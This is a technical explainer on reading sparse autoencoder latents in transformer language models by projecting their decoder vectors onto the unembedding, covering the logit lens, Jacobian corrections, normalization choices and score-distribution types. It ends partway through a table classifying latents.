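# Reading a sparse autoencoder latent from the output tokens its decoder vector promotes

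## Latents, decoder vectors and the unembedding

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. The autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few components from a large set. These components are called latents (many papers say "features"), and researchers hope that each one corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as Arabic script or the topic of refrigeration. Latents don't come with labels, so someone has to work out what each one represents.

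One way to interpret a latent takes little compute because it uses only the weights of the sparse autoencoder and the language model, without any text. Each latent has a decoder vector, which it adds to the autoencoder's reconstruction, scaled by its activation. Researchers multiply this vector by the unembedding, the matrix the language model uses to score candidates for the next token. The result, called the latent's vocabulary projection, has one score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The latent supposedly promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

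### From text to next-token scores

The language models in this report are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token can be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a punctuation mark or a single byte. GPT-2, an OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It first replaces each input token with a vector from an embedding matrix. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector contains 1,600 numbers. Each token position has a vector of this size throughout the network, called the residual stream.

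Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer), which take the residual stream as input and add their output to it. The attention heads bring information from earlier positions into the current one, so the vector at "bank" can reflect a "river" several words back. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. An early layer can influence a later one only through what it has added to the stream.

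After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called a logit, which is large when the stream points in the same direction as that token's vector. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 2.7.

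The final residual stream is the sum of everything the layers have added. The unembedding multiplies it by a matrix, which distributes over addition, so the logits are also a sum, with one term for each contribution (apart from a normalization step that rescales the stream just before the unembedding). This is why it makes sense to ask how a single vector, added somewhere in the network, affects the score of a single token.

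Some models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, a design called tied embeddings. Meta's Llama 3.1 uses two separate matrices. In a tied model, the direction that marks "coffee" as the current word also raises the score of "coffee" as the next word, so the list of tokens a latent promotes can be misleading.

### The sparse autoencoder

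The obvious components to study would be the individual neurons of an MLP, but neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that reacts to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to recover those combinations, and it consists of two equations. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the first encodes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ and the second decodes it:

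$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$ holds one number per latent, the latent's activation, and there are many more latents than numbers in $\mathbf{x}$. The function $\sigma$ outputs zero for most latents and is never negative. Lieberum and colleagues use a version that zeroes everything below a threshold learned separately for each latent. A latent "fires" when its activation is above zero. The vectors $\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$ and $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets.

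The second equation is easier to read as a sum. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write it in this form:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$, plus a penalty for using many latents at once. Lieberum and colleagues also keep every decoder vector at length one during training, so that the activation measures how strongly the latent is present.

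A latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, determines when the latent fires. The autoencoder multiplies this vector with the activations, and a large product means a strong activation. The decoder vector determines what the latent contributes when it fires. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe these roles as reading from the residual stream and writing to it. They treat a latent as the pair of vectors, whereas most earlier work identified it with the decoder vector alone. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the two sets of vectors to be equal, then let them diverge during training. The vocabulary projection uses only the decoder vector, so it does not directly show when the latent fires.

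The autoencoder is a tool for studying the language model, which runs without it. Saying that a latent "adds" its decoder vector to the residual stream means that the autoencoder attributes that part of the stream to the latent. This attribution also depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained further autoencoders on the decoder vectors of an existing one and found that a latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A token list therefore describes one latent in one dictionary, and a dictionary of another size could divide the same activations differently.

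The place in the layer that the activations come from also matters. Lieberum and colleagues trained autoencoders at three places in each layer of two Gemma 2 models: the residual stream after the MLP, the MLP output, and the attention head outputs. A latent from the residual stream describes what has accumulated up to that point, while a latent from the MLP output describes only what that layer's MLP contributed. The attention activations come from before the matrix that maps them into the residual stream, so projecting an attention latent onto the vocabulary requires first multiplying its decoder vector by that matrix.

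### What a dashboard contains

Most people first see the vocabulary projection on a dashboard, a page of basic facts about one latent. Anthropic published the first widely copied dashboards with *Towards Monosemanticity*. Callum McDougall then reproduced them in an open-source library, *SAE-VIS*, and *announcing neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes how the Neuronpedia website built on that library to host dashboards for anyone's autoencoders. Neuronpedia users can now search over 50 million latents and other vectors.

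A typical page for a latent shows activating examples, which are passages from a text corpus on which the latent fires, usually those on which it fires most strongly. It also gives the activation density, the share of tokens on which the latent fires at all. A histogram shows the distribution of vocabulary projection scores over the whole vocabulary. The page lists the ten or so tokens with the highest scores and the ten or so with the lowest beside the histogram, under headings such as "positive logits" and "negative logits". Many pages also include a short label written by a language model.

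One latent on Neuronpedia comes from layer 9 of a Gemma 2 model with 42 layers. Its autoencoder has 131,072 latents, of which about 121 fire on an average token. This one fires on 0.003% of tokens and is labeled "dashboard". Its highest-scoring tokens are " Dashboard" (2.17), "Dashboard" (2.16), "dashboard" (2.08) and " dashboard" (2.02), followed by the plural, the fragment "ashboard" and several spellings of "dash". The lowest-scoring tokens are " wymien" (−0.36), "Jews" (−0.35), " EconPapers" (−0.35) and "wine" (−0.32). These have no obvious connection, and the top score is six times as large in magnitude as the bottom one, so it is reasonable to treat the list of suppressed tokens as noise. The meaning of the promoted tokens is less clear. The latent may push the model to write "dashboard" next, or it may only represent that the current word is "dashboard", since Gemma 2 has tied embeddings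 (it uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens).

Neuronpedia labels one latent "documentation links and related topics". The latent promotes "Introduction", "Concepts", "Installation" and the Chinese word for "concept", and the tokens it suppresses include "documentation" and "official" in several languages. If the label is right, the latent fires on links to documentation, promotes words likely to come next in such a link, and suppresses the word "documentation" itself. The label doesn't describe these effects on the output.

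Other lists don't help explain the latent. A latent from layer 40 of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has the label "managed dashboard projects" on Neuronpedia, yet its top tokens include "VIDED", "Resol", "tidy" and the Korean word for clothes. None scores above 0.41, which is about the same magnitude as the score of the most suppressed token, "billy", at −0.42.

Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, describes the original labelling procedure, in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 was given a latent's top activating examples and proposed an explanation. At least one newer method on Neuronpedia also gives the labelling model the top ten promoted tokens. If a label produced this way agrees with the token list, that agreement is not independent support, because the label was partly based on the list.

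Researchers can go beyond the dashboard with ablation and steering experiments. Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero and runs the rest of the model, which is equivalent to subtracting the activation times the decoder vector from the residual stream. Steering forces the activation to a high value while the model generates text.

### Where the practice came from

*interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which multiplies GPT-2's residual stream at intermediate layers by the unembedding, as if the network had ended there. The resulting predictions often made sense. Partway through the network, the top prediction after "GPT-3, an" was "enormous" or "massive". After "We train GPT-3, an aut", it was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive".

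The logit lens did not have to work, because a network could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at every layer and still compute exactly the same predictions, which would make its middle layers unreadable. In nostalgebraist's account, this is unlikely for two reasons. Transformer layers add to a running vector, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn, and the usual training penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. Projecting the decoder vector of a middle-layer latent relies on the same assumption, that the middle and end of the network share a set of coordinates. As nostalgebraist also cautioned, the activations probably contain information that scores over tokens do not reveal.

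The logit lens is applied to the whole residual stream. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to individual vectors in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. The output of an MLP is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. They call these fixed vectors value vectors. A value vector's effect on a token's logit (again leaving normalization aside) is the product of a static score, which is the same for every input, and a dynamic coefficient, which depends on the text. Ranking the vocabulary by static score gives a list of tokens for each neuron. The vocabulary projection of a latent is the same kind of list, computed from its decoder vector instead of a value vector, with the latent's activation as the coefficient.

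Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of each of 120 value vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from a model trained on Wikipedia. A pattern had to cover at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector had "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi" near the top. The annotators tied 37% of the top tokens to some concept in GPT-2 and 55% in the Wikipedia model. For random vectors with matching statistics, the figures were 16% and 23%, so people find themes even in lists that contain none. The annotators probably also missed some patterns, because they worked without any context and often met rare words or fragments.

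*Towards Monosemanticity* brought the calculation to sparse autoencoders. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 latents and recovered 79% of the reduction in prediction error that the MLP provides. They scored the vocabulary by multiplying each decoder vector by the MLP's output weights, then by an approximation of the normalization step, and then by the unembedding. They chose a one-layer model partly because no later layer stands between the latent and the output, so a latent's effect on the logits is approximately proportional to its activation.

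Their main example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. Its histogram has a large mass of tokens around zero and a small, separate cluster far to the right, made up of Arabic characters and the bytes that begin them. Bricken and colleagues attribute the central mass to interference, a by-product of packing many concepts into few neurons. They noted that the cluster might not reflect the latent's effect on the model's predictions. The scores could be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the latent might fire only where other latents have already made Arabic tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of the normalization might be poor. They therefore ablated the latent, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. They also steered with it, and the generated text fitted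 the interpretation.

The agreement was informative because the autoencoder was trained only on MLP activations, without access to the unembedding or the model's predictions, so a sensible token list had to reflect how the model itself uses that direction. Bricken and colleagues warned, though, that the near-linear structure that made their model easy to analyse also made their findings less likely to carry over to deeper models. They were somewhat reassured that other groups had found interpretable latents in multilayer models, but those results don't show whether the latents' token lists are reliable.

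Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, applied the method to latents from the layer 8 residual stream of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. They observed that anyone who interprets these token scores in a multilayer model is implicitly using the logit lens. In such a model, the vocabulary projection estimates a latent's direct effect, the part of its influence that passes straight from the decoder vector to the unembedding. The latent also affects the output indirectly, through later attention heads and MLPs, and the token list does not include this indirect effect. Bloom and Lin therefore cautioned against reading too much into the scores, and they left it to future work to find out how far the direct effect can differ from the total effect.

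## How the projection is calculated and what it approximates

A few lines of algebra separate a latent's direct effect from its other effects. They also show which parts of the calculation depend on the text and which choices can reorder the token list.

### The formula and its derivation

In its simplest form, the vocabulary projection of latent $i$ is one matrix product:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = W_U\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

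Each token's score is the dot product of the decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ with that token's row of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. A positive score is larger the more closely the two vectors align and the longer they are.

Many researchers first pass the decoder vector through the normalization step that the model applies just before its unembedding. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this version VocabProj, and Liu and Deng use the same formula:

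$$\mathbf{s}_i = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$$

To derive it, take the residual stream at one token position after layer $\ell$. The autoencoder splits this vector into the latent's own contribution, the contributions of the other latents, a constant offset and an error $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ that the autoencoder fails to capture:

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \neq i} f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

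The later layers then add their outputs to the stream. If $\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)$ is the sum of these outputs, the final stream is $\mathbf{h}_L = \mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)$.

Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 normalize this final vector in two steps. They divide it by a single number $\sigma$, its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate), and then multiply each coordinate by its own learned gain. With the gains on the diagonal of a matrix $\Gamma$, the logits are

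$$\mathbf{o} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,W_U\,\Gamma\,\big(\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{h}_\ell)\big)$$

Multiplying out the bracket leaves one term that contains the latent's decoder vector directly:

$$\text{direct effect}_i = \frac{f_i}{\sigma}\,W_U\,\Gamma\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vocabulary projection is this term without the factor $f_i/\sigma$, which varies with the text. The token list therefore describes the direct path accurately. The projection is approximate because it ignores that $\sigma$ and $\mathbf{g}$ also depend on the latent. When the latent fires, every later attention head and MLP receives a different input and may write something different. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, $\mathbf{g}$ is zero because there are no later layers.

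The version with $\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$ gives the logits the model would produce if the final residual stream contained only the decoder vector.

### The later layers as a matrix

Raise the latent's activation by a small amount, and the stream after layer $\ell$ moves a little way along $\mathbf{d}_i$. The later layers respond, and for a small enough change their combined response is linear. A matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the final stream changes with one coordinate of the stream at layer $\ell$:

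$$J_\ell = \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_L}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell} = I + \frac{\partial \mathbf{g}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}$$

The identity matrix $I$ is there because the network carries the stream forward and only adds to it. With $\sigma$ fixed, the total effect is, to first order,

$$\text{total effect}_i \approx \frac{f_i}{\sigma}\,W_U\,\Gamma\,J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The vocabulary projection replaces the Jacobian $J_\ell$ with the identity $I$. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) similarly describe the logit lens as the special case in which the Jacobian is the identity. This replacement is exact at the last layer, but it is an assumption at earlier layers because, as they argue, a middle layer can represent a concept in any direction that later layers can use.

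A small example shows how much the replacement can matter. The stream has three coordinates, the vocabulary has four tokens, all gains are 1, and the final scale $\sigma$ stays at 2. The decoder vector is (1, 0, 0.5) and the activation is 2, so the latent adds (2, 0, 1) to the stream. Dividing by the scale gives (1, 0, 0.5), whose dot products with the token rows are the direct effects. The example then adds one neuron in a later layer, which applies a ReLU to the first coordinate and adds (−1, 1, 0) times its output to the stream.

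| Token | Unembedding row | Direct effect | Total effect with the later neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| dog | (1, 0, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| the | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| war | (−1, 2, 0) | −1 | 2 |

The neuron receives 2 from the latent and writes (−2, 2, 0), so the total change to the stream is (0, 2, 1). After division by 2, the top token is "war", and "cat" gains nothing. But a dashboard for this latent would list "cat" as its most promoted token and "war" as its most suppressed.

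In matrix form, the neuron clears the first coordinate and moves its value into the second:

$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

One can also multiply the unembedding by the Jacobian first. *U-Space* (2026) points out that this gives one direction in the earlier layer's stream for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, the direction for "war" is (−1, 2, 0) at the end of the network but (2, 2, 0) at the latent's layer, so increasing the first coordinate at that layer favours "war".

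The Jacobian is itself only a local approximation. The example so far assumes that nothing else in the stream writes to the first coordinate. If other components have already put −1 there, the latent raises the neuron's input from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, half the earlier increase. The true total effects are then 1 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.5 for "the" and "war". A Jacobian taken with the latent off gives the first column of effects in the table, and one taken with the latent on gives the second, but neither column matches the true effects.

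Real Jacobians therefore differ from one text to the next. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) averages them over a thousand prompts and over token positions to get a single matrix per layer, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. The average includes effects on the current position and all later ones, because attention heads can carry information from earlier positions to later ones. A vocabulary projection covers only the next-token scores at the position where the latent fires.

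Computing $J_\ell$ takes a modest amount of compute. For each prompt, Petrowitsch and colleagues need one forward pass through the model and one backward pass for every coordinate of the stream, and they fitted their own lens on 300 passages of up to 128 tokens. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) describes an estimate that takes less compute, using random vectors and a single backward pass that covers every starting position at once. Once $J_\ell$ is available, replacing $W_U\,\Gamma\,\mathbf{d}_i$ with $W_U\,\Gamma\,J_\ell\,\mathbf{d}_i$ for a whole dictionary takes one more matrix product. Petrowitsch and colleagues already apply the lens to individual directions, which they extract from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's. *Query Lens*, a method designed for latents, also adds the effects that later modules produce.

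Averaging can give scores that are correct in no context. If the neuron in the example is active in a quarter of all contexts, the averaged matrix gives such scores: 1.5, 1.25, 0.25 and −0.25. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) makes the related criticism that averaging over all positions lets unimportant ones add noise. In its experiments, keeping only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest Jacobians gave clearly better J-lens readings.

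### Choices that alter the scores

Two people who project the same decoder vector can publish different token lists because the formula doesn't specify several steps. The table shows some common choices applied to the direct effects in the example. The row for learned gains uses 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three coordinates.

| Choice | cat | dog | the | war | Order of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
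| None (as above) | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | |
| Divide the decoder vector by its own root mean square | 3.10 | 2.32 | 0 | −1.55 | unchanged |
| Use a final scale of 8 from some real context | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | −0.25 | unchanged |
| Subtract the mean score | 1.375 | 0.875 | −0.625 | −1.625 | unchanged |
| Apply learned gains | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | "dog" first |
| Shorten every token row to length one | 1 | 1.06 | 0 | −0.45 | "dog" first |
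| Cap the logits at 30, with "cat" already at 25 and the rest at 0 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 0 | −1.00 | "dog" first |

Dividing all of a latent's token scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order, whether that number is the root mean square of the decoder vector alone or the scale from a real context. It does change the size of the scores. In the largest GPT-2, which has a width of 1,600, a decoder vector of length one has a root mean square of 1/40, so dividing by it multiplies the scores by 40. This factor is the same for every decoder vector of length one, so the relative sizes of scores across latents in a dictionary of such vectors don't change either.

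Measures that put the scores through a softmax depend on the scale of the scores. Two tokens with scores of 0.05 and 0.04 have odds of 1.01 to 1, but multiplying both scores by 40 raises the odds to about 1.5 to 1. Liu and Deng encountered this problem when they plotted the entropy of each latent's top 100 tokens, a measure of how evenly the scores are spread. Almost all the values were near the maximum, with a few extreme outliers, so they normalized for the plot.

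Comparisons between latents also depend on how the autoencoder splits each latent's contribution between its activation and its decoder vector. Making a decoder vector ten times longer and the activation ten times smaller leaves the reconstruction unchanged but multiplies the latent's token scores by ten. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes decoder vectors of length one as standard practice, and the training procedure in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) restores that length at the end and adjusts the encoder to compensate. Even with decoder vectors of length one, a latent with a top score of 0.4 that usually fires at 50 adds twice as much to its top token as one with a top score of 2 that usually fires at 5 (at the same final scale). The token list alone doesn't show this difference, but most dashboards show both the scores and the activations.

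A latent also changes the scale. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the final stream and $o_t$ is the logit of token $t$, then, leaving later layers and gains aside, the rate at which the logit changes with the activation is

$$\frac{\partial o_t}{\partial f_i} = \frac{\mathbf{w}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i}{\sigma} - o_t\,\frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_t$ is the token's row. The second term appears because a latent that points along the existing stream makes it longer, and the normalization then shrinks every logit in proportion to its current size. Tokens that already have large logits lose the most. So in a real context the normalization can reorder a latent's effects after all, although no fixed scale can.

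Liu and Deng acknowledge that normalizing a decoder vector by itself is an approximation, and they checked whether it affects their rankings. They compared normalized and unnormalized scores in 128 attention heads across eight layers of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and found average rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.99. These are attention scores, which measure how well one latent's decoder vector matches another's inside a head of the next layer. The correlations are not evidence about token lists, because the check ranks latents instead of tokens and involves the normalization before an attention layer instead of the one before the unembedding. Neither the normalized nor the unnormalized scores use the scale of a real context, because measuring it would require running the model on a corpus, and Liu and Deng's method uses only the weights.

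The final normalization's learned gains stretch some coordinates and shrink others, so they can reorder the token list. The model always applies them, so leaving them out is a mistake. Some interpretability software multiplies the gains into the unembedding when it loads a model. The plain product then already contains them, and applying the normalization again would count them twice. Jacobian calculations also differ in whether the matrix includes the gains. Gurnee and colleagues take the Jacobian up to the stream before the final normalization and normalize afterwards, whereas *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* takes it up to the state after the normalization, so its matrix includes the scale and gains.

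GPT-2 uses an older form of normalization, which also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and adds a learned offset at the end. Because the offset doesn't depend on the latent, running decoder vectors through GPT-2's complete normalization step adds the same set of token scores to every latent's list, which can change the order of the tokens.

Centring subtracts the mean score from every token's score. This doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. It keeps the tokens in the same order but can change the sign of a token's score. In the example, "the" goes from neutral to suppressed. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), which trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding, separates the average row from what is specific to each token. The average row contributes equally to every token, so it cancels in a comparison between any two.

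With the scale fixed, a token's probability rises only if its score exceeds the average score weighted by the current probabilities, so a plain mean over the vocabulary is still not quite the right baseline. If the model already gives "cat" (score 2) a probability of 90% and "dog" (score 1.5) a probability of 10%, the weighted average is 1.95, and the latent makes "dog" less likely. Because the current probabilities depend on the text, the decoder vector alone can't determine which tokens become more probable.

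A token with a long unembedding row gets a large positive or negative score from almost any direction. In the example, a token with the row (3, 3, −1) would score 2.5, ahead of "cat", even though its row is about 59 degrees from the decoder vector and the row for "cat" is about 27 degrees from it. Such tokens can appear at the top or bottom of the lists for many unrelated latents, and they are often fragments that the model rarely saw in training.

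*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) measured the problem for directions taken from the weights of attention heads. Hard-to-interpret tokens tended to have long unembedding rows, and without correction their projections were long too. Scaling all rows to the same length removed the pattern. The same tokens had strongly negative dot products with the offset in the final normalization, so the model lowers their logits in every context. A latent that promotes one of these tokens may therefore raise its logit without changing the output, because the logit starts so low.

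Some researchers delete these tokens by hand before they rank the rest. Scaling the rows is more systematic, but it changes what the scores measure. The model multiplies by the rows at their actual lengths, so the score of 2.5 is the true direct effect. A list from scaled rows shows which tokens have rows closest in direction to the decoder vector, which is often what people want when they try to name a latent. Either list is legitimate if the author says which one it is.

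*Gemma 2* (2024) specifies that the model passes its final logits through the function $30 \tanh(o/30)$, which keeps them between −30 and 30. The function always increases, so applying it to a latent's scores would not reorder them. In a real context, however, the latent's contribution is added to an existing logit, and the cap shrinks the change by a factor that depends on that logit. Only about 53% of a small change gets through at a logit of 25, compared with almost all of it near zero. The cap therefore cuts gains most for tokens that are already likely. Adding a constant to all the uncapped logits also no longer leaves the output probabilities exactly unchanged.

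*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tested a geometric prediction of how strongly an intervention can change a model's choice between two labels. The prediction's median error was 2% to 6% in models without a cap and 28% in Gemma 2, which has one. Recomputing Gemma 2's outputs without the cap removed most of the difference. The experiments intervened on learned subspaces, not latents, but they are relevant here because the projection also treats the readout as linear and much of the published work on latents uses Gemma 2.

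Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tried the encoder vector in place of the decoder vector, and the embedding matrix in place of the unembedding matrix. For each combination, they had a language model describe each latent from its token list, then tested whether the description could be used to produce sentences on which the latent fired. The usual combination of decoder vector and unembedding matrix did best. On Llama 3.1, 27% of its descriptions passed, against 14% to 20% for the alternatives, and on GPT-2 small, 29% passed, against 21% to 25%. But the samples were only 64 and 24 latents, respectively, and the confidence intervals overlap.

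In a larger sample, the unembedding scored higher than the embedding on Gemma 2 (41% to 37%), Llama 3.1 (14% to 12%) and GPT-2 (20% to 13%), again with overlapping intervals. Gemma 2 and GPT-2 have tied embeddings, so the two matrices are identical and the gaps must come from differences in processing or from chance. The test also scored the lists on how well they predict a latent's inputs, which is an odd basis for choosing a method to describe its outputs. The derivation above is a better reason for the standard choice of the unembedding, because its two terms are the decoder vector and the unembedding.

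### Why strong activations count for so much more

A latent's direct effect on the logits grows in proportion to its activation. Because of the softmax, its effect on the odds between two tokens grows exponentially. For tokens A and B with scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ (gains included), the latent multiplies the odds of A against B by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{f_i\,(s_A - s_B)}{\sigma}\right)$$

If a latent multiplies the odds of token A against token B by 3 at one activation, it multiplies them by 3^5, or 243, at five times that activation, because the exponent is five times as large. In the example, the latent multiplies the odds of "cat" against "dog" by 1.65 at an activation of 2 and by 12.2 at an activation of 10.

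This may partly explain why texts on which a latent fires weakly often seem to have little to do with its label. At a low activation, the latent hardly shifts the choice between tokens, so firing on unrelated text does little harm to the model's predictions.

The rule applies to the direct effect, so it is a fair guide only for latents in the final layers. For earlier latents, the later layers can make the relationship nonlinear or reverse it. In the earlier case where other components have put −1 in the first coordinate, the neuron is off at an activation of 1, and the latent multiplies the odds of "cat" against "war" by about 4.5. Above 1 the neuron switches on and the odds of "cat" fall, until beyond an activation of 2.5 the latent favours "war". At 10 it multiplies the odds of "war" against "cat" by more than 1,800, whereas extrapolating from the weak activations would have predicted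 an overwhelming preference for "cat" at 10.

Even in the last layer, the logits don't keep growing with the latent's activation. A latent strong enough to dominate the residual stream also increases $\sigma$, so the logits level off at the values of $W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(\mathbf{d}_i)$. Gemma 2's cap on the logits also limits their growth. This matters for steering, where researchers deliberately push activations far above their normal range.

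### Dictionaries trained at different places

The formula applies unchanged to latents from the residual stream. It also applies to latents from an MLP's output, because the model adds that output directly to the stream, so both kinds of decoder vector use the same coordinates. Their scores mean slightly different things, however, because a residual-stream latent may describe something the network has carried along from the embedding or a much earlier layer.

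The difference matters when someone adds up direct effects. The final stream is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all attention layers and MLPs. With a dictionary for each of these outputs, the direct effects of all the latents, plus those of the embedding, the offsets and the reconstruction errors, add up to the model's logits (before any cap, and given the final scale). But adding up the direct effects of residual-stream latents from several layers counts the same content repeatedly. If the embedding of "coffee" passes through ten layers unchanged, ten dictionaries may each have a latent for it, each with its own direct effect on the logits.

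The mapping of Gemma Scope's attention latents into the stream works head by head, because their decoder vectors are rows of blocks, one per head. Each block $\mathbf{d}_i^{(h)}$ has to pass through its own head's output matrix $W_O^{(h)}$ before the results can be added:

$$\mathbf{s}_i = W_U\,\Gamma \sum_h W_O^{(h)}\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(h)}$$

Gemma 2 also normalizes the combined output of its attention heads before adding it to the stream, which applies another scale and another set of gains before $\Gamma$. The decoder vectors of a dictionary trained on an MLP's hidden neurons, like the one Bricken and colleagues used, must similarly be multiplied by the MLP's output weights. In all these cases, a decoder vector of length one generally has a different length when it reaches the stream. A score of 2 therefore represents different amounts of promotion for an attention latent and a residual-stream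 latent, even at equal activations.

For an attention latent, the direct effect also leaves out the MLP in the latent's own layer. In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, that MLP receives the attention heads' output, so it can change the latent's effect before the next layer begins.

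## Patterns found in the weights alone

A dashboard lists only the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in the vocabulary projection. In March 2024, Bloom and Lin used the scores of every token in the vocabulary to sort the latents they studied in layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

### The shape of the score distribution

Most of these latents have scores that roughly follow a bell curve, plus a few outliers on the right that often belong together. Latent 6649 is typical: its outliers have to do with statistics, and its lowest-scoring tokens have no visible theme. To find latents with other shapes, Bloom and Lin calculated three numbers for each one. The first is the standard deviation $s$, which measures how widely the scores spread around their mean $\mu$. The other two are skewness and kurtosis:

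$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^3 \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{z_t-\mu}{s}\right)^4$$

Here $z_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. Skewness is positive when the longer tail is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution.

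A few tokens can dominate the kurtosis because it depends on the fourth power of each token's distance from the mean. In a bell curve over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, moving 20 tokens to 15 standard deviations above the mean increases the standard deviation by only about 4%, but it raises the skewness from 0 to about 1.2 and the kurtosis from 3 to about 19. Moving them the same distance below the mean gives the same kurtosis and a skewness of about −1.2.

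Bloom and Lin took this approach from research on neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding in five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random seeds. They described prediction neurons, whose token scores have high kurtosis and positive skewness. One raises the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, presumably because they are years. Suppression neurons have scores with high kurtosis and negative skewness, and one lowers the score of every token that contains an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons shift the scores of most of the vocabulary, raising one part and lowering the other, so their scores have high variance.

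The same study found that between 1% and 5% of neurons in the models it examined were universal, meaning that a neuron in each separately trained copy of the model fired on much the same inputs. It identified these neurons by comparing activations over 100 million tokens of text, yet almost all of those in the later layers had one of the three weight patterns. That would be surprising if the patterns were accidents of a particular training run.

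Bloom and Lin sorted their latents into four types:

| Type | Standard deviation | Skewness | Kurtosis | What the scores favour or disfavour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.03 to 0.07 | high | no criterion | digits, words in capitals, verbs in one form |
| Suppression | no criterion | negative | low | a large group of tokens, pushed down |
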